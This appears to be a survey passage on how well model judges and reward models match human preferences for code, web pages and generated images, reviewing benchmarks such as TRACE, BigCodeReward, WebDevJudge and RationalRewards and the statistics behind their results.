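An agreement figure doesn't show what a judge gets wrong. TRACE describes each pair with a rubric and estimates how much weight people and the judge give each criterion, to look for systematic differences between them.

To write the rubric, GPT-4o listed differences between the two options in samples from each task, and three engineers explained their own choices on 30 examples per task. A model merged these differences and explanations into ten criteria per task. Another model, GPT-5.1, compared the two options in each pair on every criterion. The score s is 1 if option B satisfies the criterion better, −1 if option A does, and 0 if they are equal or if GPT-5.1 changed its answer when the options were swapped.

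The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to people's choices and a separate one to each judge's choices. Leaving aside any constant term, the model is

P(B chosen) = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀)

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula and each β is the weight of one criterion. If a judge's weight is higher than people's, the judge cares more about that criterion than they do.

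On completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code matches the expected logic and too little to whether it is explicit and clear. GPT-5 weighted the first criterion 0.57 higher than people did and the second 0.50 lower. In one example, a developer needed a function that counts, for each day, how many previous days in a row had a stock price no higher than that day's. One suggestion handled every day in a single loop, while the other set the first day's value explicitly and started the loop on the second day. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred the first suggestion, which had shorter logic, but the developer chose the second.

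In chat, judges gave more weight than people did to detailed explanations of the code, and less to solutions tailored to the user's field. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as judges preferring longer explanations and people preferring shorter ones, but the criterion was "clear, detailed explanations", which covers clarity and detail as well as length. GPT-5's weight for explanation was 0.36 higher than people's. If people were evenly split on a pair, this difference alone would lead GPT-5 to choose the more fully explained reply 59% of the time.

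When judging code edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B gave clarity less weight than people did. The researchers conclude that model judges mainly assess whether an edit carries out the instruction, while developers also want the code to be easier to read. Skywork Critic does not fit this explanation, because it gave clarity more weight than people did.

Individual mismatches are weak evidence. Comparing 13 judges on 30 criteria gives 390 comparisons, so about 20 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, and the paper lists 35. The test for individual judges also treats people's weights as exact, although they were estimated from only 500 choices per task. The clarity gap on completions is more convincing because it appears in five judges, but all five are measured against the same estimate of people's weights, so an error in that estimate would affect them all.

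### When both versions work

Developers in these datasets may have rejected some code because it was wrong. To study taste separately, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. Both versions in a pair are meant to solve the problem, but they differ in the amount of commenting, the division into functions, readability, or how running time or memory use grows with the input. Three of the study's 73 experts rated each pair from 0, a strong preference for version A, to 5, a strong preference for version B.

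Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. The gap was smallest for readability, at 1.49, and largest for commenting, at 1.93. Two people choosing uniformly at random among the six ratings would differ by 1.94 on average, so the experts had almost no shared view of how many comments are best. A judge would probably do better if it were given the preferences of a particular developer or team.

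GPT-5's ratings were spread much like the experts' overall, but it often gave a different rating to the same pair. Its ratings were 1.85 points from the experts' average, a larger gap than between two experts, even though an average is usually easier to match than one person's rating. Qwen3-Coder-30B was closer, at 1.25 points, although its ratings were much more lopsided than the experts'. A judge can therefore reproduce the overall spread of human opinion without predicting what people think of a particular program.

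The study also asked models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and separately between the programs that matched them. GPT-5's two choices agreed only 25% of the time. This is a problem for judges that write their own criteria, because a model may state a preference and then pick the code that goes against it.

### A scalar model for five kinds of quality

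Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models for five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and cover eight programming languages. They write no critiques. Each is a scalar reward model that reads a request, a program and, optionally, an instruction naming the criterion to judge by. The training loss is

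loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − λ × ln p(chosen) + μ × (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

Here r is a score and p(chosen) is the probability the model gives to the text of the preferred program. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, the second preserves the model's ability to write code, and the third keeps scores near zero. (The paper prints the third term with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would push scores away from zero.)

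The models first learned from about 110,000 general preference pairs and then from more than 350,000 code pairs. Many of the code pairs come from accepted changes on GitHub, where the version after the change counts as better than the version before. Classifiers sort the changes by criterion, and several language models must agree that each change has one clear purpose. Another model writes a request that the code could answer. The remaining pairs come from programming contests and from model-written code with deliberately inserted bugs.

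These labels reflect developers' judgment more closely than unit tests do, because a project's maintainers accepted the changes. But the maintainers were not choosing between two model outputs, and language models selected which changes to keep and identified the purpose of each.

The researchers built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in a similar way, adding existing datasets, and tested more than 50 reward models on it. These three are all based on Qwen3-8B:

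| Model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-8B, scalar | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| R3, writes its reasoning first | 52.9% | 39.9% | 29.1% | 27.2% | 29.4% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that scalar models suit this task better than generative ones. But R3's accuracy is mostly far below the 50% expected from guessing. R3 probably gave both programs the same grade in many pairs, and the researchers blame the coarseness of written scores. The test is therefore better evidence about written pointwise grades than about the value of critiques. On CodeJudgeBench, reasoning models could compare the programs directly, and they easily beat the scalar AceCodeRM.

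Themis-RM also has an advantage on this benchmark because much of its training data came from the same collection process, though from different projects and earlier dates. Its lead over other scalar models disappears on a separate test of correctness. When the 8B version of Themis-RM ranked 40 solutions to each contest problem, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the test results in all three languages tested. The correlation for CodeScaler-8B, a scalar model specialised in correctness, was 0.44 to 0.45.

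An 8B model trained only on correctness pairs was much less accurate on other qualities, scoring 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability and 58.8% on speed. Another trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1% on readability, 15 points below the model trained on all five criteria. Developers who want a reward for readable or fast code therefore need training examples of those qualities, although examples of the others also help. None of the benchmark's data comes from developers choosing between two suggestions in an editor, so the 86% that the five-criteria model scored on readability may not carry over to choices like those in TRACE.

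## Web pages, games and other programs judged by running them

A judge that reads only source code must infer what the program would do. Running the program produces execution evidence, such as logs, screenshots and recordings of use, which is closer to what people see when they choose between two web pages or games. In several studies, the same judges received increasing amounts of this evidence. For web pages, a screenshot typically raises agreement with people by one to three points. A recording of an AI agent using the page can add one or two more, though not for every judge.

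### Adding the results of a run

*BigCodeArena* introduces BigCodeReward, a benchmark built from about 4,700 of its users' votes. Each user could run both programs, click through them and edit the code before voting. The judge receives the user's requests and the final response from each of two models, then picks A, B or a tie. The tie label also covers votes that both programs were bad. The paper tests 15 judges on the code alone, then on the code with the results of running it, which could be logs, plots or screenshots.

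Thirteen of the judges improved, by 5.3 points on average. The best was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, which rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. InternVL3-78B, another open vision-language model, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, and its 38-billion-parameter version fell from 55.9% to 48.0%. The effect varied with the type of program:

| Type of program | Average gain, 13 judges | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | InternVL3-78B |
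|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | +13.7 | 56.4% → 76.5% | 49.7% → 39.2% |
| Scientific computing | +6.9 | 57.4% → 63.7% | 54.8% → 46.6% |
| Problem solving | +6.8 | 52.2% → 63.1% | 50.7% → 54.5% |
| Games | +5.4 | 58.8% → 68.8% | 60.0% → 47.0% |
| Web pages | +3.4 | 61.6% → 65.8% | 60.0% → 42.9% |
| Creative coding | +2.9 | 67.1% → 71.6% | 65.5% → 45.0% |

The researchers describe the gains as largest for diagrams and games and smaller for problem solving, but their figures support this only for diagrams. A likely reason for the pattern is that one image captures more of some programs than others. A single screenshot shows a whole diagram, and a log shows most of what an algorithm exercise produces. But the judges received only the first screen of a web application, which doesn't show whether its menus and forms work.

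InternVL3-78B got worse on every type except problem solving, where the results are mostly text, so it seems to have trouble with the images rather than with execution evidence in general. A developer who adds screenshots to a judge's input should check that the judge can use them.

### Splitting the decision into criteria

Even with this evidence, the best judge on BigCodeReward disagreed with a third of the votes. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, without retraining it. When asked for one overall verdict, the judge matched 60.4% of the votes in their test set of 3,785 comparisons.

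Their method replaces this single verdict with a series of narrower ones. The model first writes criteria for the request, such as how well a photo gallery's layout adapts to a phone screen. It then compares the two programs on each criterion and answers A, B, tie or "insufficient" evidence. If a criterion ends in a tie, the model splits it into up to two finer ones and judges those, because the original may have been too broad. Next, it judges every criterion again with the programs in the opposite order and discards any whose verdict changes. In a final call, the model reads the remaining verdicts and picks a winner or a tie. The researchers use a model for this step instead of adding up points because one serious bug can outweigh several small advantages in style.

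They also wrote guidance for the judge based on its past disagreements with people. They set aside a fifth of the votes and had the judge give a verdict and reasons for each comparison. Another model then guessed why the person had voted as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read all these records and summarised what people cared about that the judge tended to miss or overrate. The summary consisted of a short set of general principles and separate principles for each type of program. This guidance addresses a problem TRACE found, that code judges give some criteria more or less weight than developers do.

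These are the results as the researchers added each part:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 60.4% |
| Criteria, each program scored separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria, programs compared directly | 61.8% |
| + splitting tied criteria | 62.2% |
| + general guidance | 63.6% |
| + order-swap filter | 64.6% |
| + guidance for each type of program | 66.3% |

The 55.0% comes from the best of five published rubric methods that score each program separately. The others scored between 48.1% and 53.3%. Simply asking for a winner did better than all five, and comparing the programs directly on the same kind of criteria did 1.4 points better still.

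Most of the remaining improvement comes from the guidance. When the researchers gave it to the judge that gives one overall verdict, accuracy rose to 64.4%, a gain of 4.0 points out of the full method's 5.9. The criteria, splitting and filtering add the other 1.9 points but require many more calls to the model, so a developer with a limited budget could reasonably use the guidance alone.

The guidance also helped other judges, even when they wrote it themselves. Gemma-4-31B rose from 57.7% to 64.5% using the full method with its own guidance, slightly more than with Claude's. The much weaker Kimi-VL-A3B rose from 46.5% to 56.9% with its own guidance and to 60.7% with Claude's.

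The guidance relies on guesses about why people voted as they did, because voters did not have to explain their choices. These guesses improved accuracy on held-out votes, but they could still be wrong. Some of the gain may come from learning how often these voters call a tie. The guidance and the test votes also come from the same website, so the guidance may work less well for people with different habits.

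### Which human labels to match

User votes on web pages are noisy labels. For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started with 10,501 votes from WebDev Arena, a site where users compare web pages built by two models. They removed duplicates, unclear requests, requests with little interaction and pages that failed to load. Two of the researchers used the pages in a sample of 100 pairs and relabelled the pairs. They agreed with each other on 65.0% of the pairs and with the original users on 53.0%. Without ties, the figures were 91.3% and 77.4%.

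The researchers introduced a rubric for each request to make the labels more consistent. Each rubric is a tree of yes-or-no checks, about 30 on average, covering the page's purpose, what it displays and how it responds to the user. In a test on 50 pairs, two annotators using these rubrics agreed 92.0% of the time with ties included and 95.5% without them. Rubrics written by Gemini 2.5 Pro worked nearly as well as those written by people, so the researchers used them for the rest of the data. The final benchmark has 654 pairs, including 109 ties.

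The rubric mainly helped the annotators agree on when to call a tie. Even without it, they rarely disagreed about which page was better when both named a winner. Part of the change may come from the instructions for using the rubric. Annotators were told to avoid ties when they saw an important difference, and to put working features ahead of looks unless the request was about design.

Two annotators who follow the same checklist will agree more often even if it leaves out something users care about, so higher agreement does not make the labels closer to what users want. Alibaba's Qwen team also found that rubrics made human evaluators more consistent, partly by making them less inclined to favour pages that looked impressive but didn't work. That may be a better standard for a developer, but evaluators are then choosing the page that meets the requirements rather than the one they prefer.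 Accuracy on WebDevJudge and BigCodeReward therefore measures somewhat different things.

On WebDevJudge, the best judge, GPT-4.1, matched 70.3% of the labels, while people matched 84.6%. The judges usually scored both pages on 13 criteria, such as core functionality and visual consistency. The page with the higher total won, unless the totals were within one point, which counted as a tie. Pairwise judging beat pointwise judging by more than 8 percentage points on average, as it did in CriterAlign.

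### Long reasoning on web pages

WebDevJudge also includes a test of reasoning that compares two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. The instruct version answers without a long reasoning stage, while the thinking version reasons at length first. In pairwise judging, the instruct version matched 66.4% of the labels and the thinking version 63.9%. In pointwise judging, they scored 59.8% and 54.0%.

The pairwise gap is 16 of the 654 pairs, which could easily be chance. The pointwise gap is 38 pairs, which is less likely to be chance. The test did not show the 10-point gain that smaller Qwen3 models got from reasoning on general text.

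Much longer reasoning did not help here, but this doesn't show that writing a critique is useless, because the prompt asked both versions for a short explanation before the scores. Both versions read the code without a screenshot, so the thinking version had no extra evidence to reason about. The 13-point form may also have held it back, since Li, Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning models did better when the prompt simply asked for a winner. The two versions also differed in training as well as reasoning.

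### What a screenshot adds, and what an agent gets wrong

WebDevJudge tested five of the judges that can read images, giving them the code, the first screenshot or both. In pairwise judging, they averaged 60.3% with the screenshot alone, 66.8% with the code alone and 68.1% with both, so the code was much more informative than the screenshot. In pointwise judging, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did better without the screenshot.

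A screenshot cannot show whether a button works, so the researchers also built a judge that uses the page. It turns the rubric into tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance model that operates a computer by looking at the screen, carries them out. A final step adds up the passed checks. This judge scored each page separately and reached 60.6%. The closest comparison is with judges that read the code and graded each page on the same rubric. GPT-4.1 reached 65.0% that way and DeepSeek-V3 66.3%. GPT-4.1 reached 70.3% when judging pages in pairs, but that is not a fair comparison with a judge that scored them separately.

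A separate test of 502 individual features suggests why. People had tried each feature and found that 279 worked and 223 did not. The agent and GPT-4.1 were both 75.1% accurate but made opposite mistakes. The published rates imply that GPT-4.1, which read the code, approved about 97 broken features and rejected about 28 working ones, while the agent approved about 42 and rejected about 83. Code can contain a plausible handler for a button that does nothing when clicked. The agent would notice that the button doesn't work, but it may also fail to find a menu and conclude that the page doesn't have one.

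Combining the agent and the code reader raised accuracy slightly, from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers passed a check on interactive behaviour if either one approved it. This rule accepts working features that one of them missed, but it also keeps every false approval by the code reader, so it makes little use of the agent's main strength.

Neither judge was good at recognising that different designs can meet the same requirement. In one example, the rubric asked for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page labelled the same row "Presentation". A person accepted this, but the code reader and the agent rejected it despite an instruction to allow such differences.

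### Judging from a record of use

Newer agents are better at operating web pages, and a larger study tested what their recordings add. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 pairs of programs with users' votes from Code Arena, where people compare applications built by two coding agents. The programs include games, simulations, brand sites and data tools. The researchers removed ties, so random guessing would be right about half the time. They kept only programs that built successfully and votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the results.

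For each program, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna took up to 30 actions, such as clicking, dragging and typing, and looked at the screen after each one before choosing the next. The judge then received the request, the code, a screenshot of the first page and the record of Luna's use. It saw each pair of programs in both orders, and the researchers averaged its accuracy across the two.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 65.6% of the votes when given the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with the recording of the program in use. Neither the screenshot nor the recording significantly improved GPT 5.6 Luna's results as a judge, although Luna had produced the recordings. The researchers suggest that it is tuned for code and uses images poorly when comparing two programs. The format may also matter, because Gemini received the recording as a video, while judges without video support received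 separate frames.

The researchers also trained a scalar model on 20,160 earlier votes by adding a reward head to Qwen3.5-9B. It received the same kinds of evidence. They report its accuracy with the record of use as 70.2% in the introduction and 70.8% in the results. An appendix table lists 70.07% for a single model trained without the code. The figure for code alone also varies, from 68.2% to 69.7%. The scalar model's lead over Gemini is therefore between 1 and 2 points, and the record of use seems to have added about as much.

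This 9B scalar model did roughly as well with the code alone as Gemini did with all the evidence, so training on human votes from the same site helped about as much as running the programs. This supports the expectation that a scalar model trained on enough human choices can compete with a judge that writes a critique. It doesn't show that writing is a disadvantage, because nobody trained a generative reward model on the same votes. The scalar model's result is more impressive because it judged programs newer than any in its training data.

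A separate experiment on games used scalar models of three sizes, each trained on 8,640 pairs and tested on 3,327. The table compares them with Gemini's results on all types of program:

| Judge | Code | Code and screenshot | Code and record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, all programs | 65.6% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| Scalar, 4B, games | 68.8% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| Scalar, 9B, games | 68.6% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
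| Scalar, 27B, games | 69.8% | 70.7% | 71.4% |

Recordings helped at every size, by about 1.5 points over the code alone. Simulations and games benefited most across all the researchers' tests. For simulations, adding the recording to the code and a screenshot improved judges' results by 2.8 points on average. This makes sense because the first screen of a simulation shows little of how it runs. When the researchers split their results by judge and type of program, the recording significantly improved results in 14 of 28 cases and significantly worsened them in one.

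### The useful part of the recording

A record of use contains images and the text of the agent's actions and reasoning. Chi and colleagues tested these separately in the games experiment with the 9B model. The code alone gave 68.62%. Adding only the text gave 68.66%, adding only the video gave 70.21%, and adding both gave 70.18%. The whole improvement came from the video, and the text contributed nothing measurable. A scalar model may use such text less well than a judge that reasons in words, so the result might not hold for Gemini.

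Adding video frames improved accuracy more than raising screenshot resolution did. In tests without the code, accuracy stayed at about 65% when the resolution of a single screenshot was raised. It rose from 64.4% with the first frame of a video to 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26. Four frames gave most of the improvement, perhaps because a few are enough to show whether a game responds at all.

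The quality of the interaction also matters. The researchers tried two methods that take less compute: clicking at random on visible controls, and having the model plan all its actions in advance. Scalar models trained and tested on each kind of recording, again without the code, scored 67.95% with random clicks, 69.03% with a plan and 70.07% with step-by-step use. The researchers trained only one model per method, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the model trained on random clicks improved to 68.85% when tested on step-by-step recordings, which suggests that those recordings were more informative.

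Random clicking requires no model calls, which helps when a developer needs many scores, for example to use the judge as a reward in training. But it works poorly for games, where the right action depends on what has just happened.

*FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses records of visits to judge how easy a website is to learn, which a list of requirements can miss. The benchmark has 100 conversations in which a simulated user asks for ten successive changes to a site. One agent checks 3,676 specific requirements by using the finished sites. Another explores a site as a first-time visitor, sets itself tasks and tries to complete them. A separate model then compares the records of two such visits and decides which site was more usable.

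The researchers describe agreement with human annotators as "moderate to substantial", and higher for correctness than for usability. This fits the earlier evidence that judges are better at finding faults than at predicting what people like. Giving the agent tools to crop and compare images improved its agreement with people on design requirements by 1.7%, so some of its errors came from missing small visual details.

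### Why rankings can match when single verdicts do not

As noted earlier, an inaccurate judge can still rank two systems correctly if its errors are random and the sample is large. Suppose people prefer system A in 70% of comparisons, and a judge matches each vote with probability 0.6, whichever system the person chose. The judge picks A when it matches a vote for A or misses a vote for B, so its share of verdicts for A is

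0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

A still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 40 points (70 to 30) to 8 points (54 to 46). With 100 comparisons, the judge would put A ahead about 79% of the time, and with 1,000, more than 99% of the time. In general, if people prefer A with probability p and the judge matches a vote with probability a, its share of verdicts for A is

0.5 + 2 × (p − 0.5) × (a − 0.5)

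A less accurate judge therefore needs more comparisons to find the same order, about 30 times as many as human voters would in this example. If a falls below 0.5, the judge puts B first, and more comparisons only make the wrong order more certain.

Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, report a striking gap of this kind from Alibaba's Qwen team. Their judge reads the code and screenshots of a web page and scores it from 0 to 10 on each item of a checklist, which has 26 items on average. They used it to rank eight models on 671 tasks and compared the results with human annotations:

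| Judge and instructions | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.810 | 0.714 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.810 | 0.714 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 0.786 | 36.1% |

The judges' rankings are close to the human ranking, but the judges agree with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. If every comparison had a winner, agreement this low would tend to reverse the ranking. Ties probably explain much of the discrepancy, but the researchers don't say how they counted ties. Eight models and 671 tasks allow 18,788 comparisons, and the researchers report 15,698. They left out the rest, perhaps because people had called a tie or had not compared those pages.

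Ties could produce these figures. Suppose people again prefer A 70% of the time, and the judge matches 40% of their votes, reverses 25% and calls the other 35% ties. It would pick A in 35.5% of comparisons and B in 29.5%, so it would still rank A first. The small improvement with strict instructions also fits this explanation, because those instructions spread the scores out and probably produced fewer ties.

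Qwen3.6-Max has the better rank correlation but the worse agreement, so neither measure can replace the other. Its advantage in ranking is very small. The tau values mean that, of the 28 pairs among the eight models, Qwen3.6-Max ordered 25 as people did and Qwen3.7-Plus ordered 24. A developer choosing a judge for best-of-N selection, where single verdicts matter, should give more weight to the agreement figures once it is clear how ties are counted.

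Even a ranking can be too noisy to separate similar systems. The same team built a second judge that plans a list of actions, runs them in a browser and scores the recording. When the researchers repeated parts of this process up to five times, a model's Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, moved by as much as 30 points. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 40 points ahead of the Qwen model they tested.

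### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, found an even larger gap between rankings and single results. They had three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) build websites from 33 files from the design tool Figma. One judge compared screenshots of each site with the original design. Three other judges, from different companies, graded how the agent had worked, such as whether it inspected the design before coding. A human expert then made 135 pairwise comparisons of the finished sites without knowing which agent had built them.

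The expert and the judges agreed that Gemini CLI was the weakest of the three, but the judges placed Claude Code ahead of Codex, while the expert's votes did not separate them. On individual runs, Cohen's kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.08 for the finished site and 0.06 for the way the agent worked, barely better than chance. Kappa can also be low when most runs receive similar grades. With only one expert, the experiment can't show how often another person would have agreed.

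The three judges of the agents' work agreed with each other much more, with a mean kappa of 0.60 when they used a rubric written by experienced engineers and 0.46 when they used one written by a language model on the same 92 runs. The researchers conclude that expert rubrics make judges more reliable. The expert rubric does seem to have made them more consistent, although it also had four criteria instead of eight. But the judges' kappa with a person was 0.06, so they may share a standard that the person does not.

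In LH-Bench's second task, agents write programs that produce narrated videos and presentations for online courses. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each chapter, and the researchers compared its grades with 275 pairwise choices by human experts. Agreement was 46.5% with a three-point scale and 52.0% with a five-point scale, which cut the judge's ties by about half.

Both the experts and the judge ranked Claude Code first. But the experts gave Codex and Gemini CLI the same win rate, 34.2%, while the judge gave Codex 33.1% and Gemini CLI 47.8%. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge put too much weight on polished production and too little on accurate content. If they are right, the bias is consistent and more comparisons would not correct it.

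## Generated and edited images

A reward model for images has to detect faults and also estimate how much people mind them. With good enough vision, it can count the cats in two generated pictures and read the text on a sign, as a person can. But the person may still prefer the picture with a cat missing because it looks better.

### What people weigh in a picture

Image-editing benchmarks use several criteria to compare edits. The experts who labelled *GEditBench v2* (2026) compared edits on instruction following, visual quality and visual consistency, then gave an overall preference. An edit is visually consistent if it leaves unchanged whatever the request didn't mention. If a user asks to make a red car blue and the driver's face changes too, the edit is inconsistent. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), whose labels come from eight editing experts, puts the most emphasis on instruction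 following and consistency.

In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 62,500 pairs of images along with the human choice, and had it explain each choice with a list of weighted criteria. For generated images, 18% of the criteria concerned general visual quality, 15% the main subject and 10% anatomy or pose. Only 2% concerned legible text, since few requests ask for any, but where such criteria appeared they got nearly a third of the weight. For edits, the largest group (21%) concerned preserving the original image, and criteria about following the instruction had the highest average weight, at almost 40%. Because Gemini wrote these explanations after seeing the human choice, they are only indirect evidence of people's reasons.

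### How Multimodal RewardBench 2 collected its labels

Several of the studies below use *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a test for which Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pairs of generated images and 1,000 pairs of edits. The test also covers two other tasks. To remove easy pairs, the researchers first had nine models judge every pair in both orders, then dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed.

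Three professional annotators then compared each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generators had made the images. The researchers dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, whose average rating was close to the middle of the scale, or whose majority vote was a tie. About half the pairs remained. On these, annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time for generated images and 96.3% for edits.

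Those figures are far above the roughly 58% for two of the designers in Zhu and colleagues' study, but Hu and colleagues calculated them after removing the pairs people disagreed about. The benchmark's labels are reliable because it excludes many pairs where the choice is a close matter of taste. The first filter probably makes judges look worse than they would on a random sample, since it presumably removed mostly pairs that models get right. It may also slightly favour Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the nine models whose easy pairs it removed.

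Gemini 3 Pro did best, matching 74.4% of the labels on generated images and 74.9% on edits. GPT-5 matched 70.5% and 73.8%. All these judges were less accurate when comparing two images from the same generator. On generated images, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. Same-generator accuracy matters more for best-of-N selection, because the candidates usually come from one generator. Across all four tasks, a majority vote over nine samples raised accuracy by about one percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models tested, and did not improve it for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models.

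### Scalar models as the baseline

Most image reward models are scalar. Older ones such as PickScore adapt CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. HPSv3 starts from a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was trained on data from HPDv3, which has 1.17 million human comparisons according to *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026).

With so many human choices to learn from, HPSv3 ought to compete well with judges that write their reasons. Whether it does depends on the benchmark. Kan and colleagues tested it against prompted chatbots, which reasoned before naming a winner, on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and on the older GenAI-Bench:

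| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation | GenAI-Bench, generation |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, scalar | 57.6% | 70.0% |
| HPSv3, scalar | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 70.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 74.4% | 73.9% |

(The 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is identical to the published figure for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may belong to the older model.)

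HPSv3 trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points on the newer benchmark but leads it by 3 on the older one, GenAI-Bench. That lead grew slightly when three experts relabelled GenAI-Bench and kept only the pairs on which they all agreed with the original vote, so noisy labels don't explain it. Hu and colleagues suggest that scalar models are less accurate on images from newer generators because they were trained on images from earlier ones. If they are right, a scalar model needs fresh human labels as generators improve, while a large chatbot seems to handle new generators better without them.

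### RationalRewards: reasons written from the known choice

Image datasets record which picture a person chose but not why, and datasets for text judges have the same gap. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing reasons in three steps.

First, a teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the request, both images and a hint revealing which image the human chose. For an edit, it also receives the original image. The teacher compares the two images on up to four aspects: match to the request, preservation of the original, physical and visual quality, and legibility of text. For each aspect, it writes a justification and scores both images from 1 to 4. Without the hint, the teacher often picks the wrong image.

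Next, the researchers test whether the reasons lead to the choice. They give the teacher its own reasons without the hint and ask which image they support. If the answer differs from the human choice, they discard the reasons. About 72% of the pairs pass, which leaves roughly 57,600 of the original 80,000. The prompt for this check contains the request and the reasons but no images, so the check can catch reasons that are vague or support the wrong image, but a made-up fault in the losing image would pass.

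Finally, a student model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write the surviving reasons and the choice from only the request and images. The researchers also need scores for single images, chiefly to use the model as a reward when training image generators. To produce these scores, the teacher grades each image separately with the surviving comparison as a hint, and the student learns from the grades too.

### The evidence lower bound

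The researchers derive this procedure from a formula. Let x be the request and images, y the human choice, and z the written reasons. The student should give the human choice a high probability, P(y | x). But that probability is a sum over every set of reasons the student might write, and there are far too many to add up. Training can instead raise a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

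ln P(y | x) ≥ E_q[ln P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

P stands for the student's probabilities, and q is the distribution of reasons the teacher writes when it is shown the choice. E_q is an average over those reasons. The KL term measures how far q is from the distribution of reasons the student would write without being shown the choice.

The teacher's hinted reasons in the first step supply q. The filter in the second step raises the first term because it keeps only reasons from which the choice can be recovered. Imitation in the third step shrinks the KL term because, with q fixed, that term falls exactly as the student becomes more likely to write the teacher's reasons, and next-word training increases that likelihood.

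Suppose a person chose picture A because the sign in picture B is misspelled, and the teacher always gives this reason. The student mentions the misspelling half the time and then picks A with probability 0.9. The other half of the time, it discusses the colours and picks A with probability 0.3. Its overall probability of picking A is therefore 0.6. The lower bound on the log of that probability is ln(0.5 × 0.9) = ln 0.45, which is below ln 0.6. If imitating the teacher makes the student mention the misspelling 80% of the time, the bound rises to ln 0.72 and the actual probability to 0.78.

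The formula matches the procedure less closely than this suggests. The first term concerns whether the *student* can recover the choice from the reasons, but the filter tests whether the teacher can. The bound does not cover the single-image grades, as Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the RationalRewards results can show

These are the results on Multimodal RewardBench 2:

| Judge | Generation | Editing |
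|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain distillation | 57.4% | 65.6% |
| RationalRewards, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the teacher without hints | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% |

RationalRewards matched its much larger teacher model on generated images and beat it by 3 points on edited images. The paper calls it competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is fair for edited images but not for generated ones, where it is 6 points behind.

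In plain distillation, the same student learns from the same teacher and the same amount of data, but without the hints and the filter. RationalRewards beat this version by 6.8 points on generation and 4.7 on editing. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from their way of producing reasons rather than from access to a larger model alone. However, removing the hints and the filter also seems to remove the human labels from training. The gap could come largely from those labels, in which case a model that scored images without writing a critique might have gained from them too.

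The researchers did not train the obvious control, a scalar model based on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained on the same 80,000 pairs. The closest substitute is a comparison using their second version, which has the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as HPSv3 and the scalar edit model EditReward. It scored 62.3% on generation, compared with 60.2% for HPSv3, and 68.5% on editing, compared with 67.2% for EditReward. With 1,000 pairs, differences this small could be due to chance, and EditReward's figure covers only edits with a single source image.

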